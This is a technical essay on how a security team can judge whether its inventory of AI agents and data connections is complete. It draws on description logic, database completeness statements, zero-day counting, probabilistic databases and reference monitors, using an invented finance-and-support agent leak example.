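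A directory listing is good evidence that all the files in a directory are known, because the computer uses the directory to find them. The nearest equivalent for the Wiki is its own list of connectors and access tokens, if the Wiki checks that list before granting access. The support agent's entry in the inventory is weaker evidence, since the search connector works whether or not anyone updates the entry.

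### Completeness statements

Database researchers had a similar idea, which *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* traces to Motro in 1989 and Levy in 1996. Motro used statements that the answer to a whole query is complete, while Levy used statements that part of a table is complete. In the thesis *Query-driven Data Completeness Management*, Razniewski (2014) worked out how to reason with both kinds of statement.

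The thesis grew out of work with the school department of the Italian province of Bolzano, where some schools send in their data late. In its opening story, the database is still missing grades, so an administrator sees a 37% drop in the number of top maths grades at middle schools and fears that a new teaching method has failed.

Razniewski compares the available database, Dᵃ, with an ideal one, Dⁱ, that contains every true fact of the relevant kinds. The available database may have gaps but no false entries, so Dᵃ ⊆ Dⁱ. A query Q is complete if both databases give the same answer:

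Q(Dᵃ) = Q(Dⁱ)

Nobody can check this directly without the ideal database, which nobody has, but people can often vouch that part of a table is complete. A completeness statement Compl(R; G) means that the available database contains every row of table R that meets the condition G in the ideal one. For example, Compl(reads(a, Wiki); true) means that the inventory lists every agent that reads the Wiki.

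Each such statement rules out some possible worlds. If a query has the same answer in every remaining world, its certain and possible answers are the same, and the answer is complete. When this holds for the path query, "no path found" means there is certainly no dangerous path.

The statements don't have to cover every table that the query uses. In one of Razniewski's examples, a query joins a table of students with a table of exam results to find everyone who took Greek. The student table may have gaps, but the results table is complete and contains no results for Greek, so nobody took Greek, whichever students are missing. Similarly, a path can be ruled out if any link it needs certainly doesn't exist.

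Completeness statements also help with questions that contain a "not". Darari, Razniewski and Nutt (2014), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements*, consider a query for people who have tattoos and have not won an Oscar. If the data includes every Oscar winner but only some of the people with tattoos, everyone the query returns definitely meets both conditions, although the query will miss many others. Similarly, if a security team looks for paths on which nobody approves the outgoing mail, and its record of approvals is complete, every path it reports lacks approval, even if its record of connections has gaps.

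A team could generate completeness statements automatically with a rule that Razniewski and colleagues describe as common for large knowledge bases: if the record has at least one value for something, assume it has them all. They report that the rule often holds there, but for the search connector it gives opposite results depending on how the team words the entry. The inventory lists two stores that the support agent reads, so the rule would treat that list as complete and conclude that the agent doesn't read the Wiki. The inventory lists no readers of the Wiki, so under the rule that list could be incomplete, and the support agent might still read the Wiki.

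A count of connectors is better evidence. If the Wiki's settings page shows three active connectors and the inventory lists three, all of them real, the inventory isn't missing any. If the page shows four, the team knows one is missing, even if it doesn't yet know which.

### Description logic

A security team also has background knowledge, such as that anything an agent reads is a data store. Description logic is a family of formal languages for combining facts with general rules of this kind. It describes individuals, the concepts they belong to, and the roles that link them. (A role here is a relation between two individuals, not somebody's job.) DL-Liteᶠ, a small description logic, has only these kinds of sentence:

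| Sentence | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent(support agent) | Fact | The support agent is an agent |
| reads(support agent, Tickets) | Fact | The support agent reads Tickets |
| Agent ⊑ Program | Axiom | Every agent is a program |
| ∃reads ⊑ Agent | Axiom | Anything that reads something is an agent |
| ∃reads⁻ ⊑ Store | Axiom | Anything that something reads is a store |
| Store ⊑ ¬Agent | Axiom | No store is an agent |
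| funct owner | Axiom | Nothing has more than one owner |

The symbol ∃ picks out the individuals that have a link of the given kind, and the raised minus sign reverses the link's direction.

A model is a complete state of affairs in which all the facts and axioms are true, which database researchers call a possible world. A sentence is entailed if it is true in every model, and satisfiable if it is true in at least one. Description logic normally makes the open-world assumption, so a model can contain links and individuals that nobody recorded, as long as they break no axiom.

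The simplest way to add some closed-world reasoning is to close a whole concept or role. *Polynomial Rewritings from Expressive Description Logics with Closed Predicates* (Ahmetaj, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2019) gives an example. Alice is a bachelor's student. Every student attends some course, and bachelor's students can't attend graduate courses. The record has two courses, c₁ and c₂, and c₂ is a graduate course. Alice might be attending a course that isn't in the record, but if the list of courses is closed, she must be attending c₁.

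Recording a third course would make this conclusion uncertain again. A reported dangerous path can become uncertain in the same way. A team might reason that a connector must read the Wiki because it can't open any other store on a closed list. If somebody then adds a product handbook to the list, the path through the Wiki is no longer certain. Adding a store doesn't create this uncertainty if every connection in the path is recorded.

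Closing whole concepts and roles can also make reasoning much slower. In DL-Lite without closed predicates, an ordinary database query can find the certain answers. *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates* (Lutz, Seylan and Wolter, 2018) shows that closing predicates makes even some simple queries at least as hard as the three-colour problem for networks. For one version of DL-Lite, it proves that a set of axioms stays easy for every query only if closing the predicates never changes an answer on data consistent with the axioms. A particular query may still be easy, which would be enough for a team with one fixed question.

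### Core-closed knowledge bases

*Closed- and Open-world Reasoning in DL-Lite for Cloud Infrastructure Security* (Cauli, Ortiz and Piterman, 2021) avoids this cost by closing roles and concepts only around particular individuals. The paper's goal is to check cloud systems before anyone builds them. Companies often describe such a system in a configuration file, which the cloud provider uses to create the storage, servers and connections. The file gives the full settings of each new resource, but it can also refer to existing resources, perhaps in someone else's account, whose settings the person writing the file can't see.

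An earlier attempt used a richer logic that could imitate closed-world reasoning but was slow and cumbersome to use, according to Cauli's *Pre-deployment Description Logic-based Reasoning for Cloud Infrastructure Security* (2022). The later method divides the knowledge base into four components. In the running example, a bucket is a storage container in Amazon's cloud, and logsStore links a bucket to the place that stores its logs.

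| Component | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The provider's rules for how resources can be set up | ∃logsStore ⊑ Bucket, ∃logsStore⁻ ⊑ Bucket |
| M | The facts in the configuration file | Bucket(data), logsStore(data, logs) |
| T | General background knowledge | Bucket ⊑ Storage |
| A | Known facts about everything outside the file | Storage(externalStorage) |

S and M together form the core, which is why Cauli and colleagues call the whole a core-closed knowledge base. The file declares the bucket named "data", so all its settings are known. The bucket named "logs" is a boundary resource because the file mentions it but doesn't declare it.

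The method treats a fact as false if it uses the provider's vocabulary, involves a declared resource and is not in M. The data bucket therefore has no second log store, and no other bucket stores its logs in the data bucket. The researchers justify this by pointing out that the data bucket doesn't exist yet, so any further settings would be in the file, and nothing outside could already be linked to the bucket.

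The logs bucket is different because it may or may not be encrypted, and it may keep its own logs anywhere, including in itself. The rules in S do imply that it is a bucket, because anything that receives logs is one.

### MUST and MAY queries

A security review should confirm that protections such as encryption are certainly present, but it should report a weakness even if it only might be present. Cauli and colleagues therefore put MUST in front of a query to check whether it is entailed, or MAY to check whether it is satisfiable.

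Their example of a possible weakness is a bucket that stores its own logs:

MAY logsStore(x, x)

The answer includes the logs bucket but not the data bucket. A purely open-world method would also report the data bucket, which is the kind of false alarm the researchers want to avoid.

Queries can also be combined, for example to find buckets that may hold logs but are not certain to be encrypted. The table shows the answers to each part of this query for the three named individuals.

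| Question | data | logs | externalStorage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUST it be a bucket? | yes | yes | no |
| MAY some bucket keep its logs there? | no | yes | yes |
| MUST it be encrypted? | no | no | no |

The combined query returns only the logs bucket, because nothing else is certain to meet all the conditions. The data bucket isn't encrypted either, but it doesn't hold logs. The external storage may hold logs, but it may not be a bucket.

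To answer a MUST query, the method uses the axioms to rewrite it as an ordinary database query. For a MAY query, it tries to construct a possible world in which the query is true. If part of the query involves a declared resource and the provider's vocabulary, the method has to find a matching fact in M. It can invent facts for the remaining parts, as long as the result doesn't contradict an axiom.

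For a fixed query and fixed axioms, the memory needed to evaluate any combination of MUST and MAY grows only logarithmically with the size of the configuration. If the query can grow too, the problem is NP-complete, so long and complicated queries could be slow. This is still far better than the earlier, richer logic, in which even checking the knowledge base for contradictions was NEXPTIME-complete, which means it takes exponential time or more in the worst case. These are mathematical bounds, and the paper doesn't report running times.

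### The finance and support example with a closed core

The company has the code of both agents, so it seems natural to put them in the core and leave the five stores and destinations at the boundary. M then contains the six recorded flows. The team asks about the path that the search connector would complete:

MAY (flow(Ledger, finance agent) ∧ flow(finance agent, Wiki) ∧ flow(Wiki, support agent) ∧ flow(support agent, Outbound))

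The method returns "no" even if the connector is already live. The missing flow from the Wiki involves the support agent, which is in the core, so the method treats the flow as false. Cauli and colleagues' reason for doing this is that nothing can be linked to a bucket that doesn't exist yet. That reason doesn't apply here, because the support agent is already running and the support department can add a connector on a settings page.

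The team has to separate what the code does from what people can add later. It can use one role, codeFlow, for flows in the agents' code, and another, connector, for links that people set up elsewhere. The first belongs to the closed vocabulary. The second belongs to the open vocabulary, which the method leaves open even for individuals in the core. The query becomes:

MAY (codeFlow(Ledger, finance agent) ∧ codeFlow(finance agent, Wiki) ∧ connector(Wiki, support agent) ∧ codeFlow(support agent, Outbound))

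The query now returns "yes", while the same query with MUST returns "no". Both answers are correct for a team that hasn't checked the Wiki's connectors, because a path is possible but not certain. If the team finds and records the search connector, the MUST query also returns "yes".

If the team instead establishes that the Wiki has no connectors, MAY gives "no" for this path. That isn't enough for the whole deployment, because marketing's newsletter agent could read the Wiki through its own code. For a certain "no" about every path, including paths through agents nobody has recorded, three completeness statements are enough:

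| Statement | Where the evidence could come from |
|---|---|
| The record has every flow out of the Ledger | The accounting system's access list |
| The record has every flow out of the finance agent | The agent's code and its hosting platform's settings |
| The record has every flow out of the Wiki | The Wiki's list of users, connectors and access tokens |

To see why, suppose that some path carries Ledger data to Outbound. The path starts inside the group of the Ledger, the finance agent and the Wiki, and it ends outside, so one of its links must leave the group. That link starts at one of the three members, so by the completeness statements it is in the record. But none of the six recorded flows leaves the group, so no such path exists.

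This argument works without a complete list of agents. The newsletter agent doesn't have to be identified as an agent, because a complete record of the flows out of the Wiki would include the flow to it. The argument also requires no information about the support agent, even though that agent would send the leaked data. The most useful core for this policy is therefore the Ledger, the finance agent and the Wiki, rather than the two agents.

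The team needs all three statements unless it has other information. For example, if the record of flows out of the Wiki might be incomplete, an unrecorded system could be mailing the Wiki's pages to customers.

A weaker statement about the Wiki would be easier to establish, but it may not be enough. Suppose the team confirms only that it has recorded every agent that both reads the Wiki and sends mail. This could be true even if an unrecorded agent turns Wiki pages into tickets, because that agent doesn't send mail. The support agent would then read the tickets and could quote them to a customer.

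### When a completeness statement is false

The argument fails if any of the three statements is false, and the search will not reveal the error. For example, a team with a complete list of the finance agent's tools might conclude that it has recorded every flow out of the agent. The statement about tools would be true, but the statement about flows would be false because the agent's run log is an unrecorded flow. The team would get a "no" that looks certain while the leak through Tickets stays open.

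The error is the same as in an ordinary closed-world search, but it is easier to find because someone has vouched for the flows out of the finance agent, which nobody does in an ordinary search. A reviewer can ask who that person was and whether they thought about logs.

A program can also find some gaps by comparing the record with the axioms. *Actions over Core-closed Knowledge Bases* (Cauli, Ortiz and Piterman, 2022) considers a rule that every bucket must have a logging configuration. If M contains a bucket without one, the record breaks the rule. The consistency check in their 2021 work would have missed this, because it assumed that M already satisfied such rules. The 2022 paper adds a separate polynomial-time check, but it can find only missing items that a rule requires. No rule requires a support agent to have a search connector, so the check wouldn't detect that one was missing.

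### Paths of any length

MUST and MAY queries are also limited by path length. They are built from conjunctive queries, each of which lists a fixed number of links that must all hold, so no single conjunctive query covers every length. A query for four-link paths can find the path through the search connector but would miss the path through the run log and Tickets, which has five links. The team could write a separate query for each length, but only up to some limit. A path search covers every length by applying the same rule at each link, but DL-Liteᶠ can't express that rule. Cauli and colleagues call data flow "a central aspect of security" and leave it for future work, because it would require more complex axioms.

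DL-Liteᶠ also allows only one condition on the left of an axiom, so the team can't write an axiom in which two capabilities together produce a third. It can still use a query to check whether an agent has both.

In the finance and support example, the team can avoid both limits by going back to an ordinary search of the inventory plus all permitted additions, using the completeness statements to decide which additions to permit. This search doesn't apply general axioms automatically, so the team has to work out for itself which additions the axioms rule out.

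### When the deployment changes

A completeness statement can become false over time. Razniewski studies this by distinguishing steps that change the world from steps that copy the changes into a database. In one example, a school secretary spends each day either signing enrolment applications or entering the signed ones into the database. The database is complete after a day of entering applications, but may be out of date after a day of signing them.

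An agent inventory could work the same way. If a program copies the Wiki's list of connectors every night, the inventory is complete for those connectors just after the copy, but stops being complete when the support department switches on the search connector the next morning. Darari and colleagues suggest timestamping completeness statements, which would at least show that this one describes the previous night.

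Cauli and colleagues (2022) describe a method for checking changes before they are made. An action can create, modify or delete declared resources. Given an action and a MUST or MAY query, the method checks whether any choice of inputs would change the query's answer. For fixed actions and queries, the check takes time polynomial in the size of the configuration.

Suppose the Wiki is in the core and the action is "let x read the Wiki". If x is the support agent, the answer to "MUST there be a path from the Ledger to Outbound?" changes from "no" to "yes". The team could therefore learn once for the action, before anyone requests a particular connector, that this kind of change needs a fresh check.

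Cauli and colleagues also search for sequences of actions that lead to a given state. In their example, the goal is a bucket encrypted with a key that the system regularly replaces. One plan enables regular replacement of the existing key, and two longer plans create a new key. The same method can search for a sequence that ends in an undesirable state. At the company, one change might let the finance agent write to a product handbook and a later change might let the support agent read it, completing a path that neither change would complete alone.

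If actions can create an unlimited number of new resources, no program can always decide whether such a sequence exists. The researchers therefore fix a finite set of names in advance. Their search then always finishes, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of names.

Actions change only M, so the method doesn't predict changes that outsiders make. It would not have predicted the lapse of Salesforce's trusted domain. The team also has to list the possible actions, and it can miss a settings page as easily as a connector.

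Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-Compliance*, take a different approach that doesn't require a list of future actions. They study access policies in which organisations define groups of users, partly by referring to each other's groups. Some groups are growth-restricted, meaning nobody may add a rule that puts new members in them. Other groups can change freely. To check whether an outsider could ever join a sensitive group, they assume that every unrestricted group has grown as much as possible. If the outsider is still not in the sensitive group, no permitted change can put them there. This check takes polynomial time, but checking whether one group will always contain another can be much harder.

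The reasoning is the same as for searching the inventory with all permitted additions, but it covers future changes as well as unknown facts about the present. For the company, it would mean restricting growth in the flows out of the Ledger, the finance agent and the Wiki. The "no" then holds for as long as the company enforces the restrictions.

Restricting a group doesn't always stop it from gaining members. If the Wiki's rule lets anyone in the "support tools" group read it, a new support tool can read the Wiki even though nobody has changed that rule. The team would have to restrict the support tools group too, along with any groups that feed into it.

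### Use with AI agents

Cauli and colleagues developed their method for Amazon's cloud configuration files, and Li, Mitchell and Winsborough studied access policies. Neither group applied its method to AI agents. Among tools made for agents, *ACaM* comes close because it records UNKNOWN for code it can't resolve, but it doesn't let a team state that part of a deployment is complete. Takashita's checker requires completeness for one write function, but it can't represent an open part.

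An agent's settings file is similar enough to a cloud configuration file that a company could probably adapt the core-closed method for it. Someone would still have to add data flow to the logic and decide for each agent which links people can create outside the file.

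## How much would have to be missing for the result to be wrong?

A team that can't establish a completeness statement it needs can still ask how much would have to be missing from the inventory for a dangerous path to exist. An empty search result is fragile if one forgotten connector would be enough, but it deserves more trust if a path would require four unrelated omissions at once. The team can count the omissions or estimate how probable they are, and counting needs fewer assumptions.

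### Counting unknown flaws in a network

Network security has a similar problem with zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers can use before the software's makers know about them. Nobody can list these flaws, and many researchers thought the risk they pose couldn't be measured. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed counting how many such flaws an attacker would need.

*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a small network. An attacker on the internet wants full control of host 2, an internal machine that accepts remote logins through a service called SSH. Host 1, another internal machine, runs a web server as well as SSH. A firewall blocks incoming connections to host 2, and none of the software has a known flaw. A search for attack paths therefore finds nothing, whether the administrator leaves host 1's own filter open to everyone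 or restricts its SSH logins to approved addresses. The open setting then looks better because it is simpler.

The two settings differ once unknown flaws count:

| Attacker's route | Flaws needed, filter open | Flaws needed, SSH restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Web server on host 1, then SSH on host 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SSH on host 1, then SSH on host 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Firewall, then SSH on host 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the filter open, the second route needs only one flaw because both machines run SSH, and the same flaw opens both. Restricting SSH means that the attacker needs a flaw in the filter too. The network's score is the smallest number in its column:

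k = the fewest distinct unknown flaws in any sequence of attacks that reaches the target

So k is 1 with the filter open and 2 with SSH restricted. A higher k is better because an attacker is less likely to have two flaws at once than one, since each is useful only until somebody discloses and fixes it. If flaws turn up independently, the probability of having all k at once falls exponentially with k, but the score doesn't rely on that. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues start from the worst case, in which nobody can say how likely any particular flaw is.

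Finding the exact value of k is NP-hard, so it may be impractical for a large network. But an administrator often needs to know only whether k reaches a fixed threshold, such as three, and checking that takes polynomial time.

The method needs a complete map of the network's machines and services, although their flaws can be unknown. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, three of whom helped invent the method, list this requirement among its limitations in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*.

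### Smallest unsafe additions

For agents, it is natural to count missing connections. Spera studies a version of this problem called MinUnsafeAdd, which is to find the fewest rules someone would have to add to a safe system before it could do something forbidden. Spera has in mind an attacker who slips new tool calls into a running session. But the same number is also the fewest omissions that could make a "safe" result wrong, since a rule has the same effect whether an attacker added it or the inventory left it out.

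If any rule may be added, one missing rule is always enough to make the result wrong, because that rule could lead straight to the forbidden capability. *Safety is Non-Compositional* defines a related "acquisition distance", the fewest capabilities a system would have to gain in order to reach a given one. As defined, this distance also never exceeds one, because the system could gain the target capability itself. A useful count therefore has to be limited to additions that might really exist, which again requires the list of permitted additions.

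Once a team has that list, counting the omissions is easy in an ordinary graph. The program gives each recorded edge a weight of zero and each permitted unrecorded edge a weight of one, then finds the route from the confidential data to the exit with the lowest total weight. That total is the smallest number of missing edges that would make the result wrong.

Counting the missing rules needed for a leak is harder when the leak requires several capabilities at once. Suppose it requires ten, and each rule that might be missing would supply several of them. Finding the fewest rules that supply all ten is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. *Safety is Non-Compositional* states that MinUnsafeAdd is NP-hard for budgets of two or more added rules, while a program can check a single added rule in polynomial time. A team with an explicit list of candidates can still try every combination up to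 a fixed size, and 14 candidates make only 91 pairs. The search becomes hard when the budget can grow with the size of the problem.

Spera's companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), examines single additions to a telephone company's customer-service system with 12 capabilities, two of them forbidden. If an added rule has two preconditions and produces one forbidden capability, there are at most 132 possible rules to check.

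The paper also gives what it calls a complete list of the system's dangerous combinations, so that a gate can check new agents against it without a full search. The list has two entries: the forbidden capability c₁₁ by itself, and the pair c₃ and c₁₀, which together produce the other forbidden capability. But one of the paper's rules gives c₃ to any system that has c₁, so the pair c₁ and c₁₀ is also dangerous, and the list omits it. The paper's payment agent starts with both, so the gate would clear this agent when checking it alone, while a full search would flag it. Comparing the list with everything the agent can reach, instead of what it starts with, would fix the error. The omission occurred even though the example has only 12 capabilities and six rules, and the list came with a proof.

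### The margin in the finance and support example

The margin is the smallest number of unrecorded connections that would complete a dangerous path. Five of the 14 unrecorded connections, such as the support agent reading the Wiki, would each complete one alone. The margin is therefore one, the lowest it can be when no dangerous path has been found.

Raising the margin can take more than one change. Suppose the company limits the support agent to sorting tickets, so it no longer answers customers. That removes the recorded flow from the support agent to Outbound, but the margin is still one, because the finance agent might have an unrecorded way to send mail. If the team also confirms that the finance agent has no way to send mail, the margin rises to two. Ledger data could then reach Outbound only if there were both an unrecorded route to the support agent and an unrecorded way for that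 agent to send mail. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues likewise warn that none of the usual ways to harden a network is certain to increase k.

The team also has to decide what counts as one omission. The path through the run log uses two unrecorded flows, from the finance agent to the log and from the log to Tickets. A single feature of the hosting platform creates both, so counting them as two would overstate the margin, just as counting the SSH flaw twice would overstate k. Marketing's newsletter agent also adds two connections, one from the Wiki and one to Outbound, but forgetting the agent is only one omission. If whole agents may be missing, the margin is one for almost any company whose confidential data reaches a store that new agents can read.

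A margin of one is a warning, but judging how serious it is requires probabilities. The margin is one whether five connections could each complete a path or only one could, and whether that one is a popular search connector or something nobody would ever set up.

### Giving each unrecorded connection a probability

A probabilistic database stores a probability with each fact. In the standard version, the facts are independent and any fact missing from the database has probability zero, which is the closed-world assumption again. *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2016) illustrates the problem with this assumption using NELL, a large knowledge base that a program builds from web pages. According to NELL, the probability that the actor Pattinson worked for the director Hardwicke is zero, though he did.

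Their alternative lets every unlisted fact have any probability from zero up to a limit, λ. A question then gets a range instead of a single number. If the question is monotone, both ends are easy to find:

- The lowest probability comes from giving every unlisted fact probability zero.
- The highest comes from giving every unlisted fact probability λ.

With λ at 0.3, the probability that Pattinson worked for Hardwicke could be as high as 0.51, and the probability that he worked for at least one director could be as high as 0.82. The closed-world version gave zero for both, although the second must be at least as likely as the first.

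Ceylan and colleagues prove this rule for questions that list a fixed number of links. It also holds for path searches of any length, because making a connection more likely cannot make a path less likely.

In the finance and support example, a dangerous path exists exactly when at least one of the five connections does. If the five are independent and each has probability λ, then:

P(dangerous path) = 1 − (1 − λ)⁵

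| λ | Highest probability of a dangerous path |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9% |
| 0.02 | 9.6% |
| 0.05 | 22.6% |
| 0.50 | 96.9% |

The last row gives the same answer as treating all possible worlds as equally likely, which means each unrecorded connection has a 50% chance of existing.

By the same calculation, a larger margin makes a wrong result much less likely. When the margin is two, the support agent needs both its unrecorded way to send mail and at least one of four unrecorded routes from the Ledger. At λ = 0.02, the probability is 0.02 × (1 − 0.98⁴), or about 0.16%, compared with 9.6% before.

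These figures depend on λ, which has no obvious value for an inventory. It has a clear meaning in the knowledge bases that Ceylan and colleagues had in mind, because the programs that build them propose many facts, each with a probability, and discard those below a threshold. Any proposed fact that is missing must therefore have scored below that threshold. In NELL, 99% of the remaining facts have a probability above 0.91. The search connector, however, is missing from the inventory because nobody told the security team about it, not because it had a low score.

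A single λ also has to be at least as high as the probability of the most likely connection. If the support agent has a 20% chance of reading the Wiki and the other four connections have a 1% chance each, the true probability of a path is about 23%. Setting λ to 0.2 for all five would give 67%. A team that can tell plausible connections from implausible ones should give them separate limits.

### Agents that are not on the list

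Ceylan and colleagues assume that the facts concern a fixed, finite set of entities. Grohe and Lindner (2019), in *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption*, point out that this leaves the database open to new facts but not to new entities. The company's 9.6% therefore includes the possibility of an unrecorded link between the support agent and the Wiki, but the newsletter agent gets no probability because it isn't one of the seven nodes.

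Grohe and Lindner extend the model to infinitely many entities. If the facts are independent, the expected number of true ones must be finite, so a team couldn't give every imaginable agent the same λ and would have to treat most of them as extremely unlikely.

A security team can more simply estimate how many unlisted agents would carry Ledger data to Outbound. The probability that at least one exists can't exceed the expected number of them. If the team expects 0.1, for instance because it thinks about one company in ten has one such agent, the unlisted agents add at most ten percentage points to the 9.6%. It is hard to find evidence for an estimate like 0.1.

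### Estimating what nobody has seen

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. Razniewski and colleagues include the overlap between samples among the ways to judge how complete a knowledge base is, and a security team could use capture-recapture to estimate the total number of connections.

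Suppose, in an invented case, that a larger company looks for connections in two ways. A scan of network traffic finds 60, a review of access tokens finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The review found 30 of the scan's 60, so it seems to find about half of what exists. Its 50 should then be half of the total:

estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two methods together found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different connections, so about 20 remain unseen. Razniewski and colleagues use "recall" for the share of true facts that a record contains, so the merged list has a recall of 80%. With numbers this small, chance matters a lot. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 84 to 115 for the total, so anything from about 4 to 35 connections could be unseen.

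To get from there to λ, the team also needs the number of possible connections that neither method found. If 1,000 pairs of an agent and a store have no recorded connection, and 20 of them are really connected, the average probability of a connection is 2%. That average can't serve as λ, which is meant to be an upper limit, because the likeliest pairs will be well above 2%, and they may well be the ones that matter.

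A second approach, species estimation, needs only one series of observations. Someone who has recorded many butterflies, and has seen many species exactly once, should expect to find more new ones. Under the Good–Turing rule, the probability that the next observation is a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. Software testers use such estimates when they run a program on huge numbers of random inputs. They treat each distinct behaviour as a species and estimate how likely the next input is to reveal a new one, which helps them decide when to stop.

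Suppose the company's logs contain 10,000 tool calls, and 20 connections appear in them exactly once. The probability that the next call uses an unseen connection is then about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. This figure estimates how often agents use unseen connections, so a connector that somebody has switched on but no agent has tried adds almost nothing to it, even though that connector could complete a dangerous path tomorrow.

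### Where the estimates break down

Capture-recapture assumes that the two methods find things independently, but discovery tools often miss the same things. Suppose the company in the invented case also has 50 connections on employees' laptops that neither the traffic scan nor the token review can detect. The counts are still 60, 50 and 30, and the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150.

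Real lists can be worse, as in the case Trent reported, where Defender and Microsoft's security dashboard showed the same five MCP servers. The dashboard gets its list from Defender, so their agreement is no evidence of completeness, even though it gives an estimate of exactly five servers with none unseen.

The estimate can be too low even when neither method influences the other, if some connections are easier to find than others. Suppose each method finds 90% of 50 easy connections and 10% of 50 hard ones. On average, each method finds 50 connections, and both find the same 41. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the methods have found 59, so the team would conclude that it is missing about two connections when it is missing 41.

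Other errors make the estimate too high. If the two methods give the same connection different names, the team misses a match. Missing five of the 30 matches would raise the estimated total from 100 to 120. Two methods that cover different parts of the company will also have little overlap, which makes the estimate far too high. The team therefore can't treat the estimate as a minimum, although shared blind spots seem the more likely problem.

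The connections aren't independent either. One employee may switch on several connectors in an afternoon, and one platform setting may create a dozen. How much this matters depends on the margin. With a margin of one and a 2% chance for each of the five connections, the probability of a path is between 2%, if they always appear together, and 10%, if no two ever do. The 9.6% from assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case. With a margin of two, independence gave 0.16%, but if a single setting lets the support agent both read the Wiki and send mail, the true figure could be as high as 2%. A larger margin is therefore reassuring mostly because we assume the omissions are unrelated.

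Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for the connection that the team missed, whereas the estimates describe what employees connect in ordinary work. Attackers can also wait for a missing connection to appear. If each of the five connections had a new 2% chance of existing every month, the probability of a path opening at some point in the year would be about 70%. An attacker who can inject instructions or steal a token may also be able to create the missing connection, in which case the probability of it existing by accident hardly matters. The margin is more useful against attackers because it measures how many separate things they have to achieve.

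### How far should an empty search shift belief?

Suppose that before running the search, the team thinks there is a probability p that the company has a dangerous path. Let m be the probability that the search would miss such a path, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a path after an empty result is:

P(path | empty) = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If m is 1, the search misses every path and the formula returns p, so the team learns nothing from the empty result. If m is 0, the probability falls to zero.

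The inventory's recall gives a rough value for m. The search can find a four-link path only if all four links are in the inventory. If each link is included with probability r, independently of the others, the search finds the path with probability r⁴. The table uses an invented value of 30% for p.

| Share of connections in the inventory | Chance of finding a four-link path | Probability of a path after an empty search |
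|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 29% |
| 80% | 41% | 20% |
| 95% | 81% | 7% |
| 99% | 96% | 2% |

The two methods in the invented case together found 80% of the connections. A search of that inventory would miss most four-link paths, so an empty result should lower the team's estimate of the chance that a dangerous path exists only from 30% to 20%. An empty result becomes strong evidence only when the inventory is nearly complete. Real omissions cluster, since a missing agent's links are all missing too, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower.

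An empty result is also slight evidence that the inventory is incomplete. By the table's figures, a search would come back empty about 98% of the time on an inventory with half the connections, compared with 70% on a complete one. A team that thought the two equally likely before the search should now think there is a 58% chance that half the connections are missing. The shift is small, but few people reading a clean report would expect it to count against the inventory.

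The table is for someone who knows roughly how complete the inventory is but hasn't looked at its contents. The finance and support team can be more specific. Suppose it began with a 20% chance that the recorded connections contained a dangerous path and, using λ = 0.02, a 9.6% chance that an unrecorded connection completed one. If the two are independent, the overall probability was about 28%. The empty search rules out the first possibility but leaves the second at 9.6%. Running the search again, or buying a faster tool that searches the same inventory, can't lower that figure.

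Evidence about the unrecorded connections can lower the probability of a dangerous path. Suppose the team opens the Wiki's settings page and finds no connector for the support agent, and suppose the page would show such a connector nine times out of ten if it existed. The probability of that connection falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and the probability of a dangerous path falls from 9.6% to 8.0%. If similar checks on the other four connections also found nothing, the probability of a dangerous path would fall to about 1%.

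This updating works only if the team started with a probability above zero for the unrecorded connections. Ceylan and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so a system that follows it can't learn a fact it has treated as impossible. A team that reads the inventory as a closed world gives every unrecorded connection a probability of zero. Strictly speaking, it should go on believing that the search connector doesn't exist even after seeing it in a log.

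The starting value matters less once the team has done the checks. With λ at 0.05, the probability of a path begins at 22.6% instead of 9.6%, and the same five checks reduce it to 2.6% instead of 1%. Two people who disagree this much about λ would start 13 percentage points apart and end about one and a half points apart.

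## Can a deployment be built so that unlisted connections do not work?

The security team can check the Wiki's settings page and find no search connector, but the support department can still switch one on the next morning. The company could avoid this problem by using the inventory to determine which connections are allowed. If its systems refuse every connection that isn't in the inventory, an approach known as default denial, a forgotten connector carries no data, and the inventory is complete because no connection outside it works.

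### Reference monitors

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a component that sits between programs and the data they use and checks whether each access is permitted. It has to meet three conditions:

- No program can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, with no way around it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

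Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) turned the second condition into a design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The paper also recommends listing what is permitted instead of what is forbidden, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something that should work, and somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

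Suppose the support department adds a connector that isn't in the inventory. A path search that relies on the inventory will miss the connector and can falsely report "no dangerous path found". If a gate blocks unlisted connectors, the department will find within minutes that the connector doesn't work and will have to tell the security team.

Complete mediation is hard to build. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that even systems designed for security contain flaws that let people get around the controls. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that some of the principles had become standard practice but complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

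### Gates for agents

A company can block unlisted connections at several points. One is a tool gateway, a server that receives all of an agent's tool calls and forwards only calls to tools on an approved list. If an MCP server adds new tools, the agent can't use them until somebody approves them.

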